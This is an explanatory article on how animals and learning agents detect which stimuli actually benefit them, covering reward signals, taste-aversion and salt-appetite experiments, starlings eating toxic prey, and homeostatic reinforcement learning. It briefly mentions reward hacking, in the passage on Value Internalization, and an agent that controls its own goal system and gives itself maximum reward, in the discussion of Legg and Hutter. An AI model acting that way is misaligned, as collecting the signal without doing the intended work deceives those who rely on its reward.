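# Detecting external rewards: how an agent can infer which stimuli benefit its objective

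## What it means to detect a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use the theory to model animal learning, although an animal receives no score. A rat that finds an unfamiliar berry has to work out whether eating it will benefit the rat, using the berry's colour, smell and taste and the condition of its own body. A robot that works where nobody scores it has much the same problem.

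An agent's *objective* is whatever measures its success, whether or not the agent can perceive that measure. For an animal, the objective is roughly survival and reproduction. An *external reward* is an object or event that actually advances the objective. The general problem is to infer from observations which things are external rewards. A *reward detector* is the part of the agent that estimates their benefit from observations, memory and bodily state.

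Detectors can go wrong in different ways. A poisonous mushroom can look and taste much like an edible one. The illness comes hours later, after the animal has eaten other things that could equally have caused it.

A jay that buries an acorn gives up a meal that day and benefits months later, if it finds the acorn again and eats it.

In some laboratory tasks, a coloured panel at the start of a maze indicates which of two goals will lead to a reward. The panel itself provides no reward, but a well-trained animal or program sees it before every success.

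### The textbook picture

In the standard theory, the *agent* is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation* and chooses an *action*, and the environment changes, partly as a result. The observation can leave out important information about the environment's *state*, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and the agent then has to infer the situation from the history of the interaction. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed.

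An agent receives a *reward signal* with each observation, a number that defines how good the outcome is. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) treat every perception as a pair of an observation and a reward. Their example has four pairs: cold with a reward of 0, warm with 1, hot with 0.3 and roasting with 0. The agent needs these rewards to rank the four sensations, but it can tell from them that warm is best without knowing what heat does to it.

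The agent tries to maximise the total reward over the future, which the theory calls the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes at the next step, for 7.29 if it comes three steps later, and for about 0.05 if it comes fifty steps later. The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the return from a given situation. A situation can have a high value but no reward. For example, a chess program that receives +1 only for winning still learns to assign a high value to a strong middle-game position, because wins tend to follow from it.

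All of this depends on the reward number, and the theory doesn't explain where that number comes from. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, considers this omission an advantage on the whole, because it let the theory develop without assumptions about particular cases. But the origin of the number is what an account of reward detection needs to explain.

### The critic inside the organism

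In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, a part of the environment called the *critic* evaluates the agent's behaviour and issues the reward signal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this picture "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals, and they offer a second diagram that divides the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the animal's skin, and it supplies only sensations. The internal environment consists of the animal's bodily and nervous systems, and it contains the critic. A box labelled "organism" encloses the internal environment and the learning agent, so the agent is only the part of the animal that learns from reward.

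When a thirsty dog drinks from a puddle, the water on its tongue produces a sensation, which the internal environment combines with signals of dehydration. The critic turns this combination into a reward signal, a number that the puddle itself does not supply. The learning component receives the number, adjusts its policy and issues a decision. The muscles, which are also part of the internal environment, turn that decision into an action on the world. Barto also allows that a pat on the head may trigger a reward signal, and that a memory may do so without any outside event.

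The redrawn diagram also clarifies the term "reward". Barto quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more" and distinguishes them from the reward signals that neurons produce. In reinforcement learning, "reward" means a reward signal in this sense.

Legg and Hutter had made a similar concession three years earlier. They observed that a universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that reward is strictly "an interpretation of the state of the environment". They thought the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret that state. They also recognized that the agent must not control this system, because it would then always give itself the maximum reward. For convenience, they treated the goal system as part of the environment.

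Placing the critic inside the agent doesn't solve the problem, because something still has to make the critic respond to the right things. In artificial intelligence, an engineer writes the reward function. For animals, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) names evolution as the ultimate source of the reward function and favors theories that derive reward from the body's need to keep its essential variables within viable bounds. These theories explain why a dehydrated animal needs water, but they generally don't explain how it learns that the clear liquid in front of it will meet that need. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this gap even in the more sophisticated versions. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, also treat the design of the reward function in biological systems as an open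 challenge.

The critic can also be wrong. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues keep the reward function strictly separate from the objective, which they call fitness. In their simulations, the reward functions that produced the most fitness were not plain copies of it. Even sex and childhood play, they write, are "merely predictors of evolutionary success, not that success itself". The critic's number therefore defines what counts as good within the learning component, but it is only an estimate of what is good for the whole organism.

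### Benefit, defined

To judge whether a detector is right, one needs a definition of benefit that does not mention the agent's own signals. Let $U$ be the agent's eventual success on its objective, such as offspring raised or tasks completed. The benefit of a stimulus $x$ in a state $s$ is the expected success if the stimulus occurs, minus the expected success if it does not:

$$B(x,s) = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid s, \mathrm{do}(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid s, \mathrm{do}(\text{not } x)\,]$$

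The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever is still left to chance. The notation $\mathrm{do}(x)$ comes from the study of causation and means that something makes $x$ occur while leaving the rest of the situation as it was. The comparison is therefore between two versions of the same situation, not between occasions when $x$ happened to occur and occasions when it did not, which may differ in many other ways.

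The state $s$ includes the body as well as the world, and benefit changes with both. In a foraging simulation in *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions* (2019), agents should collect one type of item and avoid another in summer, and do the reverse in winter. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a controller that monitors internal variables such as battery level and generates a stronger motivational signal as the deficit grows. Animals adjust similarly. Barto recounts an experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned, while hungry, to run along an alley for food. When Mollenauer tested them well fed, they ran more slowly at once, before they could find out that the food was now worth less to them.

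Benefit also depends on what the agent will do next. A key is worth nothing to an agent that never tries the door. The same object may be useless to a novice and valuable to an expert, so a detector has to account for the agent's policy.

### Why correlation with success is not enough

Three kinds of stimulus tend to come before success, and they call for different behaviour.

Sugar that enters a starving animal's blood helps the animal whatever it does next, so the sugar has *terminal* value relative to the objective, meaning it counts as an end. An acorn buried by a jay has only *instrumental* value, as a means to a later meal, and has no value if the jay never digs it up. A coloured panel in a maze that indicates which action will be rewarded is a *task cue*, which brings no benefit itself.

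Suppose, for illustration, that in each case the agent succeeds every time the stimulus occurs and half the time when it does not. In the panel case, the food is on the left whenever the panel is green, the agent has learned to go left on green, and it guesses when the panel is dark. An experimenter then intervenes, first by producing the stimulus at will, and then by also preventing the agent from using it.

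| Stimulus | Success when it occurs naturally | Success when the experimenter produces it | Success when the experimenter produces it and blocks the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in the blood | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Buried acorn | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Green panel | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The green panel's figure drops to 50% in the second test because the experimenter lights the panel without moving the food, so the agent goes left every time but finds the food there only half the time. An agent that only counts what precedes success has just the first column of figures, where every row is the same, and no amount of additional data of that kind will help it tell the rows apart.

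The panel is still useful, because with it the agent always finds the food instead of having to guess. But it helps only because its colour is linked to the food's location, and producing the colour artificially breaks that link. An agent that mistakes the panel for a reward might spend its time lighting panels. Similarly, an agent that mistakes burying acorns for an end in itself would keep burying them and starve.

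Ordinary reinforcement learning blurs these distinctions by design. Barto describes how a stimulus that repeatedly precedes a reward becomes a *secondary reinforcer*, which can strengthen behaviour by itself. Sugar, acorn and panel could all acquire a high value in this way. Singh and colleagues note that a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the reward it predicts continues to follow. The high values therefore do little lasting harm as long as a real reward signal keeps arriving, but an agent without that signal has no such correction.

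### Where the evidence can come from

An agent can inherit some knowledge of which stimuli benefit it. Barto argues that evolution can attach reward to features that stayed constant over many generations, such as the general look of places where food tends to be, but not to features that change from one generation to the next, such as the food's exact location. Artificial evolution can produce something similar. In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020), some networks that never received a reward signal evolved neurons that respond to the sight of a reward.

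Where the world changes too fast for inborn responses, the agent has to rely on later consequences. *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-level Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes a simulated world with black food and white food, where the poisonous colour is chosen at random from time to time. No fixed colour preference can work there, so the agent has to interact with the food to find out which kind is poisonous. A wrong choice produces a penalty signal, but the agents have to acquire over generations the knowledge that it stands for pain, revulsion or hunger. Similarly, a stomach ache counts as evidence against a mushroom only for an animal that already treats stomach aches as bad. Some inborn starting point, even a small one, therefore seems unavoidable.

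The agent can also run deliberate tests. An animal may nibble a new food, then eat nothing else while it waits for any effects, which is close to the experimenter's intervention in the table. Such tests are the most direct way to separate causes from stimuli that merely accompany them, but they take time and are sometimes harmful themselves.

An agent can also learn which stimuli are beneficial from other agents. A young animal can watch what its elders eat, and a child can learn from approval and disapproval. *Value Internalization* (2024) models how a learner adopts values from social reward, and finds that incomplete internalization leads to something like reward hacking, in which an agent collects the signal without doing what it was meant to encourage. Copying others can also mislead an agent because their bodies and objectives may differ from its own. For example, food that nourishes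 a vulture may kill another animal that eats it.

### Two neighbouring problems

Detecting a reward differs from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which *Artificial Empathy* (2026) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour, citing work by Ng and Russell from 2000. In a recent variant, described in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a predictor is given only the states and actions of a learner that is still improving, and has to predict the learner's reward function. In both cases, the behaviour is informative because the observed agent is already pursuing the reward. An agent that has to detect its own rewards cannot infer them from its own behaviour in this way, because its past choices reflect the same ignorance it is trying to overcome. It can use these methods to infer what other agents want, but what they want may or may not benefit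 the observer.

Exploration is the other related problem, but it usually assumes that the agent can see its rewards. A gambler facing a row of slot machines does not know which one pays best, and has to divide the evening between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. This is hard, but every pull shows the gambler how many coins have come out. If the machines instead gave tokens of various colours and nobody had told the gambler what the tokens were worth, more pulls would show which machine gives which colour, but not whether a blue token is worth more than a red one.

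The worth of the tokens is then a *latent reward*, which counts toward the agent's objective but which the agent does not see. Exploring more cleverly may not be enough to learn it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* reports that the general problem, in which reward depends on a hidden state, is unlearnable even under assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. A reward is *identifiable* if enough data would single out the correct answer. Whether it is identifiable in a given case depends on what the agent can observe besides the tokens and on what it can assume from the start.

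## Toxic food and food without nourishment

Poison can take hours to act, so when a rat falls ill, the cause could be any of many earlier events, such as several meals, a walk through wet grass or a clap of thunder. The most recent event is usually the wrong one to blame, but a rat that blamed all of them would soon have nothing to eat.

### Which events a rat blames

The psychologist John Garcia came across the problem while studying low doses of radiation. The radiation seemed to have little effect on his rats, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the chamber had plastic bottles and the home cages had glass ones, which suggested that the rats were reacting to a slight difference in taste. When Garcia and his colleagues flavoured the chamber water with saccharin, the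 rats drank far less.

*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) compared taste with light and noise as warnings of illness or shock. Rats licked a spout that gave saccharin-flavoured water, and the licking also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and shocked the others' feet. After several such trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while those that had been shocked mainly avoided the light and noise.

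The reversal rules out two simpler explanations. If rats just learned more easily about tastes, the shocked rats would also have avoided the taste more than the light and noise. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both the taste and the light and noise more than the shocked rats did. *Cues* (Garcia, McGowan and colleagues, 1968) found the same pattern with food pellets: rats linked the pellets' flavour to illness and their size to shock.

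Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals had rejected the 1966 paper, and that one reviewer had objected that "we did not know how X-ray reinforcement worked". But some of the scepticism was fair. The experiment had no control groups, as Domjan points out, so it didn't show how the rats would have behaved without training. Rescorla and Holland objected in 1976 that illness might make a rat wary of all tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, without the rat connecting any particular event with the punishment.

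Domjan and his student Van Miller found that this wariness exists but fades quickly. Shocked rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after the shock but not five minutes later. Rats injected with lithium avoided a new taste 35 minutes after the injection but not six hours later. To rule out this effect, Miller and Domjan gave every rat they trained both punishments. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received either lithium or a shock. The next day it received the other punishment, with no light or taste beforehand. In the final test, the rats almost completely avoided saccharin if illness had followed it and the light if a shock had followed it, but they had learned nothing when shock followed saccharin or illness followed the light.

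Rats might still have learned this bias while growing up, since every meal pairs tastes with sensations from the gut. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested one-day-old rats, using a cardboard floor instead of the light and noise. The pups avoided the taste after illness and the cardboard after shock, so the bias is probably inborn. Domjan warns that the evidence is more limited than its fame suggests. He counts fewer than a dozen papers that make the full comparison, out of about three thousand on taste aversion.

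### What the rat assumes beforehand

In the 1966 experiment, the taste, the light and the noise all came before the punishment equally often, so an ill rat could not have learned to blame the taste from what happened at the spout. It must already have had an assumption about which kinds of event can cause which kinds of harm.

Such an assumption can let a rat identify the probable cause of an illness after a single episode. Suppose a rat's assumptions make a new berry 100 times as likely as a familiar grain to have caused an illness, and 1,000 times as likely as a clap of thunder. All three came before the illness, which fits each of them equally well, so the odds of berry to grain to thunder remain 100 to 1 to 0.1. If one of the three is responsible, the probability that it is the berry is 100/101.1, or about 99%. A rat without these assumptions would give each candidate a probability of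 one third, and would have to fall ill again, in different circumstances, to learn more.

Rozin (1971) drew a stronger conclusion from Garcia's work, that the mechanisms of learning differ from one situation to another. The main evidence is that animals can learn a taste aversion even when illness comes long after the taste. In a 1967 experiment by Smith and Roll, described in SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, thirsty rats drank a new saccharin solution and received X-rays between half an hour and 12 hours later. The rats could learn the aversion even when the delay was 12 hours. According to Domjan, nobody has found learning across delays of four to six hours in any other situation.

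Domjan describes a theory by Revusky that the rat's bias lets it connect a taste with an illness that comes hours later. The rat does not treat the sights and sounds in between as possible causes of illness, so they do not compete with the taste. The newborn rats are a problem for this theory because they had the bias but learned to avoid the taste only if the injection followed immediately. A delay of 30 minutes was too long. Learning over long delays must therefore also require something that develops later, and Domjan reports that tolerance for delay grows in young rats at about the same age as other forms of working memory.

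### How a mouse's brain bridges the delay

*A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) studies how the brains of mice connect food with later illness. The experiment relied on animals' tendency to blame new foods for illness far more readily than familiar ones. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and which the others had drunk on four earlier days. Half an hour later, they received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Two days after the injection, the mice for which the drink had been new strongly avoided it, while the mice that already knew it still preferred it to water.

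The researchers then mapped activity across the whole brain while mice drank, while they were ill, and when they tasted the drink again days later. Only a network of regions in the amygdala responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at all three stages. A group of neurons in the hindbrain, the CGRP neurons, signals the illness to this network. When the researchers used light to switch on these neurons half an hour after the drink, the mice learned to avoid a new flavour even though they had received no lithium.

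A flavour and an illness signal could meet in the amygdala in several ways. The neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the illness begins, the illness might reactivate them, or it might activate different neurons that only later become part of the memory. To decide between these, Zimmerman and colleagues recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala of mice. The new flavour activated 34% of them and water activated 11%. Almost all of them became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which rules out continuous activity. The illness signal then reactivated the neurons for the new flavour and had little effect on the ones for water. The flavour neurons that reacted most to the signal also responded more strongly to the drink at the later test. In mice without CGRP neurons, lithium no longer had this selective effect, and the mice learned less well.

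It is less clear what marks the right neurons during the half hour between drinking and illness. Reinforcement learning programs often use an *eligibility trace*, a temporary mark on recent events that lets a late reward change their estimated value. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that an enzyme, protein kinase A, could start such a trace in the amygdala, because its activity there rises after a new flavour but hardly changes after a familiar one. In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) propose acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that hindbrain neurons release in the amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill.

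An animal in the wild may well eat two new foods before it falls ill. The 2025 recordings compared a new flavour only with water, and Zimmerman and colleagues leave open how well the reactivation can distinguish between two new flavours tasted recently.

### Mistaken blame and empty sweetness

The animals in all of these experiments wrongly concluded that saccharin or Kool-Aid had made them ill, when the experimenters had caused the illness with lithium, X-rays or a beam of light. Green and Rachlin, in *Learned taste aversions in rats*, obtained the same effect by spinning rats on a turntable. Rats that drank saccharin avoided it later even if the experimenters had waited nine hours before spinning them. The saccharin was harmless, since the rats would have felt just as bad without it. Assuming that a new food caused the nausea works well enough in nature, where new food is a common cause.

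An animal can also make the reverse mistake and treat a food as nourishing when it isn't. Sweetness normally signals sugar, but saccharin is sweet and has no calories. The Kool-Aid in the 2025 study contained saccharin and no sugar, yet the mice that knew it was safe still preferred it to water.

Animals can partly correct this mistake because the gut supplies a second measurement. Mice given both sugar water and artificially sweetened water come to prefer the sugar water, although both taste sweet. *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) describes how animals quickly estimate nutrient content from flavour, then receive slower signals from the gut. It identifies a pathway of dopamine neurons that specializes in learning about nutrient content from both.

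A preference for sugar over sweetener doesn't prove much by itself, since the mice may like the taste of sugar better. Experimenters can avoid this problem by putting nutrients directly into the stomach while the animal tastes something else. *The effects of intragastric infusion of umami solutions* describes how animals come to prefer a flavour they tasted during such an infusion, and how damage to the amygdala abolishes this learning. The gut's signals are therefore enough to make a flavour attractive. They can also lead the animal to attribute a benefit to a flavour that supplied none of the nutrients, just as Green and Rachlin's rats attributed an illness to a harmless flavour.

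### How sure an eater needs to be

A mouse that drinks sweetener wastes some effort, while a mouse that drinks poison may die. An animal should therefore demand more evidence before it eats a doubtful food than before it rejects one. Let $p$ be the probability that the food is safe, $b$ the benefit of eating it if it is safe, and $c$ the harm if it is not. Eating is better than leaving the food alone when

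$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

With a benefit of 2 and a harm of 10, the animal should eat only if the probability that the food is safe is above 10/12, or 0.83. If the animal is hungry and the same meal is worth 8 to it, the threshold drops to 10/18, or 0.56. A hungry animal should therefore eat a mushroom that has a 0.7 probability of being safe, while a well-fed one should refuse it, even though both have the same evidence and interpret it the same way. So an observer who sees an animal refuse a food can't conclude that the animal considers it poisonous.

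The same reasoning underlies signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on ambiguous evidence when one of the two possible errors is worse than the other. Hamalainen and Thorogood discuss Lynn's proposal to apply it to predators that meet prey with warning colours, instead of traditional theories in which a predator needs a fixed amount of experience to learn to avoid them.

### Starlings that eat prey they know to be toxic

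The rule above assumes that the food is either safe or harmful and that the animal doesn't know which. But many insects are both toxic and nutritious, and an experienced bird may already know this. Such a bird has nothing left to find out, so only the net effect matters, which is the value of the nutrients in its present condition minus the harm from the toxin. If the toxin does 5 units of harm, a well-fed bird that gains 2 units from the nutrients loses 3 overall by eating the insect, while a hungry bird that gains 8 has a net benefit of 3.

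Barnett, Bateson and Rowe (2007), in *State-dependent decision making*, tested this with six starlings. They injected some mealworms with water and others with quinine, which is bitter and mildly toxic, and marked each kind with a disc of coloured paper under the dish. After the birds had learned the colours, the experimenters alternated periods of plentiful and restricted food. The birds weighed about 5% less when food was restricted. In each condition, the experimenters offered every bird 64 mealworms of each kind, one at a time.

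| Condition | Harmless mealworms eaten, out of 64 | Toxic mealworms eaten, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 60.8 | 23.0 |
| Restricted food | 64.0 | 62.3 |

Barnett and colleagues tested whether hunger had made the birds careless or had changed what the mealworms were worth to them. They offered the hungry birds one mealworm of each kind at the same time, and the birds mostly took the harmless one. The birds still favoured its colour when neither mealworm contained quinine, and they chose at random when the quinine was present but the colour cues were removed. The hungry birds therefore knew from the colours which mealworms were toxic.

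*Educated predators make strategic decisions to eat defended prey* (Barnett, Skelhorn and colleagues, 2012) reports a later experiment in which starlings ate mealworms containing one of two strengths of quinine. The birds ate more of the mildly toxic mealworms than of the more toxic ones. As they lost weight, they ate more of both kinds but still preferred the milder ones.

Cold has a similar effect to hunger. Chatelain, Halpin and Rowe (2013), in *Ambient temperature influences birds' decisions to eat toxic prey*, lowered the temperature around eight starlings from 20 °C to 6 °C, and the birds ate more toxic mealworms as it fell. The likely reason is that a bird burns more energy to keep warm. The direct evidence for this is weak, because the birds did not lose weight or fat, did not eat more of their ordinary food, and moved about less.

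Whether starlings eat toxic prey also depends on the alternatives. Halpin, Skelhorn and Rowe (2013), in *Predators' decisions to eat defended prey*, found that starlings ate fewer toxic mealworms when the harmless ones were large. The size of the toxic mealworms made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the birds weigh nutrients against toxin, since a larger mealworm should contain more nutrients. These experiments show that hungry starlings treat toxic mealworms as worth eating, but they don't measure whether eating them improves the birds' chances of survival.

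### Why mistaken avoidance lasts

An animal that wrongly believes a food is poisonous will avoid it, and so will never have the harmless meal that could correct the belief. One of Green and Rachlin's rats could avoid saccharin for the rest of its life without encountering any evidence that it is safe. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because an animal that wrongly believes a food is safe will eat it and probably find out.

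Starlings that keep eating some toxic prey are better able to discover when it is no longer toxic. In the 2012 experiment, when the birds could pick one mealworm from each pair, they chose an average of 9.0 mildly toxic mealworms and 2.0 more toxic ones. When the experimenters kept the colours but replaced the quinine with water, the averages were 7.8 and 4.2, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the birds may have been learning that the toxin had gone, which they could do only because they still ate mealworms of both colours.

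Hunger can produce the same correction by accident. An animal that assigns a mushroom a 0.7 probability of being safe refuses it when well fed but eats it when hungry. Eating it may then show that the mushroom is harmless.

The animal could also test the food on purpose. The eating rule counts only the present meal and ignores what the animal would learn from it. Suppose that a nibble brings a tenth of the benefit or harm of a full meal, that it settles whether the food is safe, and that a safe food will provide 20 further meals worth 2 each. With the well-fed animal's figures, the nibble is worth taking when

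$$0.1\,[\,2p - 10(1-p)\,] + 40p > 0,$$

which holds for any $p$ above about 0.024. The threshold for a full meal was 0.83. An animal that follows the simple rule will therefore refuse many foods that it ought to test. Permanent avoidance makes more sense if even a nibble can kill, or if the animal has plenty of other food and gains little from one more kind.

An animal is less likely to wrongly blame a food for illness if it has eaten that food safely before. The mice that had drunk Kool-Aid on four earlier days did not start avoiding it after a single illness. But past safe meals also make an animal slow to suspect a familiar food that has spoiled or become contaminated.

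### Simulated foragers that recognize poison by sight

A simulated agent can eat poison many times, because the simulation restarts after each death. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) describes agents trained to forage in a simulated field based on the computer game Doom. An agent sees the field through a small colour image and has a satiety level between 0 and 100, which falls steadily. The agent dies when the level reaches zero. The field contains five kinds of nourishment, which add between 10 and 50 points, and five kinds of poison, which subtract between 5 and 25. An agent that never moves survives for 200 frames.

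The researchers varied how hard the food was to recognize. In the easiest version, all nourishment looked like red apples and all poison like blue ones. In harder versions, each kind of food appeared as a striped patch, a handwritten digit or a photograph from one category, such as cats or ships. The digits and photographs varied from one item to the next, so an agent had to recognize the whole category. The agents learned to approach nourishment and avoid poison in every version, but much less reliably with photographs. In the photograph version, only agents with a *recurrent* network, which carries information over from earlier images, lived for more than a few hundred frames.

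Some agents also received their own satiety level as an input. The input barely improved their ability to tell foods apart, but they lived longer. They stopped in front of a nourishing object and waited until they were hungry enough to use all of it, whereas agents without the input often ate when nearly full and wasted part of the food. Sokoloski and colleagues found that the recurrent networks could estimate satiety from memory, but did not use the estimate to avoid waste unless they received the level directly.

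These agents solved a hard problem of perception, but the simulation left out most of what makes poison difficult for a rat. Their reward at every frame was their current satiety, so unlike networks that evolve to sort edible from poisonous food without a reward signal, they never had to discover that being fed is good. Each food also changed satiety as soon as the agent picked it up. Even so, most agents trained for 8 billion frames, more than seven years at the game's normal speed, while a mouse can learn to avoid a new flavour after one illness. If the simulated poison had taken hours to act, reward would have dropped long after the agent had moved on to other food, and the agent would have had to work out which meal was responsible.

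## Salt that becomes a reward when the body lacks it

An animal can respond correctly to a need it has never had. The starlings that ate toxic mealworms don't show this, because they had presumably been hungry before and could have learned the value of food when hungry. Salt is useful for studying this ability because laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food and almost never run short. A rat with enough sodium finds very salty water disgusting, while a rat that lacks sodium drinks it eagerly.

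### The lever that rats avoided and then gnawed

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid directly into their mouths. Occasionally, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the tube then delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound came before a sugar solution, and no liquid followed a third lever. The rats' actions had no effect on what the tubes delivered.

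After at least 50 pairings of levers and liquids, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers again without any liquid, so the rats had never tasted the strong salt solution while they lacked sodium.

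The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, and their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, so the injections had not just made them more interested in levers in general.

The rats received the salt solution again only after this test, and they reacted to it mostly with the tongue movements that rats make when they like a taste. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Five days after the test, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution since recovering.

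### Why stored rewards are not enough

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning keeps one number for the lever, $V$, which estimates the reward that follows it. After each delivery, the program moves $V$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward $r$ that it has just received:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Suppose each delivery of salt has a reward of −5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $V$ starts at zero, it is about −4.97 after 50 deliveries. The injections do not change $V$. When the lever then appears without any liquid, the reward is 0 and $V$ rises to −4.48. More such trials would bring $V$ closer to zero but never above it, so the program would never come to favour the lever. Even if the salt arrived and now had a reward of +5, $V$ would become positive only after seven deliveries, whereas the rats favoured the lever before any such delivery.

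Giving the program its sodium level as an additional input would not solve the problem, because the program has no data from a low-sodium state. It would either carry over the negative estimate or have no useful estimate. A program designed to explore when uncertain might try all the levers, but the rats went to the salt lever and ignored the one that predicted nothing.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction when the animal meets it again. The psychologist Frederick Toates had suggested something similar in the 1980s, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts: a learned cue for food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one, just as food itself does. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009). If one leaves out rewards that come later, it adds the logarithm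 of a factor $\kappa$, which depends on the current state of the brain, to the cue's stored value:

$$\tilde{V} = r + \log \kappa$$

When the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, $\kappa$ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the stored value doesn't change. If the stored value is −5, the lever becomes attractive once $\kappa$ is above about 148. Multiplying the stored value by a positive factor could not make the lever attractive, because the result would still be negative.

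But if the same $\log \kappa$ applied to every lever, the lever that predicted nothing would also have become attractive. The factor must therefore apply specifically to the salt lever, so the rats must have remembered that saltiness, not just something unpleasant, followed it. Robinson and Berridge accept this and attribute the change to a sensory memory of saltiness. The formula doesn't explain how the brain works out that saltiness is now good.

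### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the value of an outcome from the body's needs. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as sodium, glucose or temperature, has a *set point*, its ideal level. The *drive* is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. For one quantity with level $h$ and set point $h^*$, the simplest version gives a dose $k$ the reward

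$$r = |h^* - h| - |h^* - (h + k)|.$$

Suppose that the set point for sodium is 10 and that a mouthful of salt water raises the level by 3. At level 10, the mouthful increases the rat's distance from the set point from 0 to 3, so its reward is −3. At level 4, it reduces the distance from 6 to 3, so its reward is +3. The reward changes sign at level 8.5, where the mouthful would leave the rat as far above the set point as it had been below it.

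In this simple version, the mouthful is worth 3 at both level 7 and level 4, although the rat at level 4 needs it more. The exponents in Keramati and Gutkin's general formula can correct this. If the drive is the square of the distance, for example, the mouthful is worth 9 at level 7 and 27 at level 4.

They also prove that an agent that maximises these rewards keeps its body as close to the set points as possible over time, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, a rat that let its sodium fall from 10 to 4 and then restored it would receive −6 and +6, which total zero, the same as if it had stayed at 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recovery one step later counts for only 5.4, so the total is −0.6.

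An animal can't wait until it has digested a mouthful to find out how much its sodium level has changed. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the animal estimates the change from taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals like saccharin.

This definition makes salt rewarding to a depleted rat once the rat tastes it, but doesn't alone explain why the rat approached the lever beforehand. In the basic version of the theory, an agent learns the value of each action in each bodily state, and Keramati and Gutkin note that it has to experience a state to learn what an action is worth there. They also describe a *model-based* version, in which the agent learns what outcome to expect and then calculates the reward from its present needs. In the salt experiment, such an agent would learn at level 10 that the lever precedes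 a dose of 3. At level 4, it would calculate a reward of +3 before tasting any salt at that level.

### A learned prediction and an inborn response

The model-based version requires the brain to apply its inborn measure of need to something it only expects. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes (2024), who studies motivation in the brain for its relevance to future AI, tries to explain how that could work. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a *steering subsystem*, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem contains inborn circuits, one of which in effect follows the rule that tasting salt is good when the body lacks it.

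The difficulty is that levers did not exist when these circuits evolved. Each rat learns its own pattern of brain activity for the lever, and its genes cannot specify in advance which pattern will come to mean that salt is on its way. Byrnes has considered three ways in which the steering subsystem could get this information:

- The cortex constantly predicts its own sensory inputs, and a connection carries its prediction for the salt taste buds to the steering subsystem. Byrnes found little independent evidence for such a connection.
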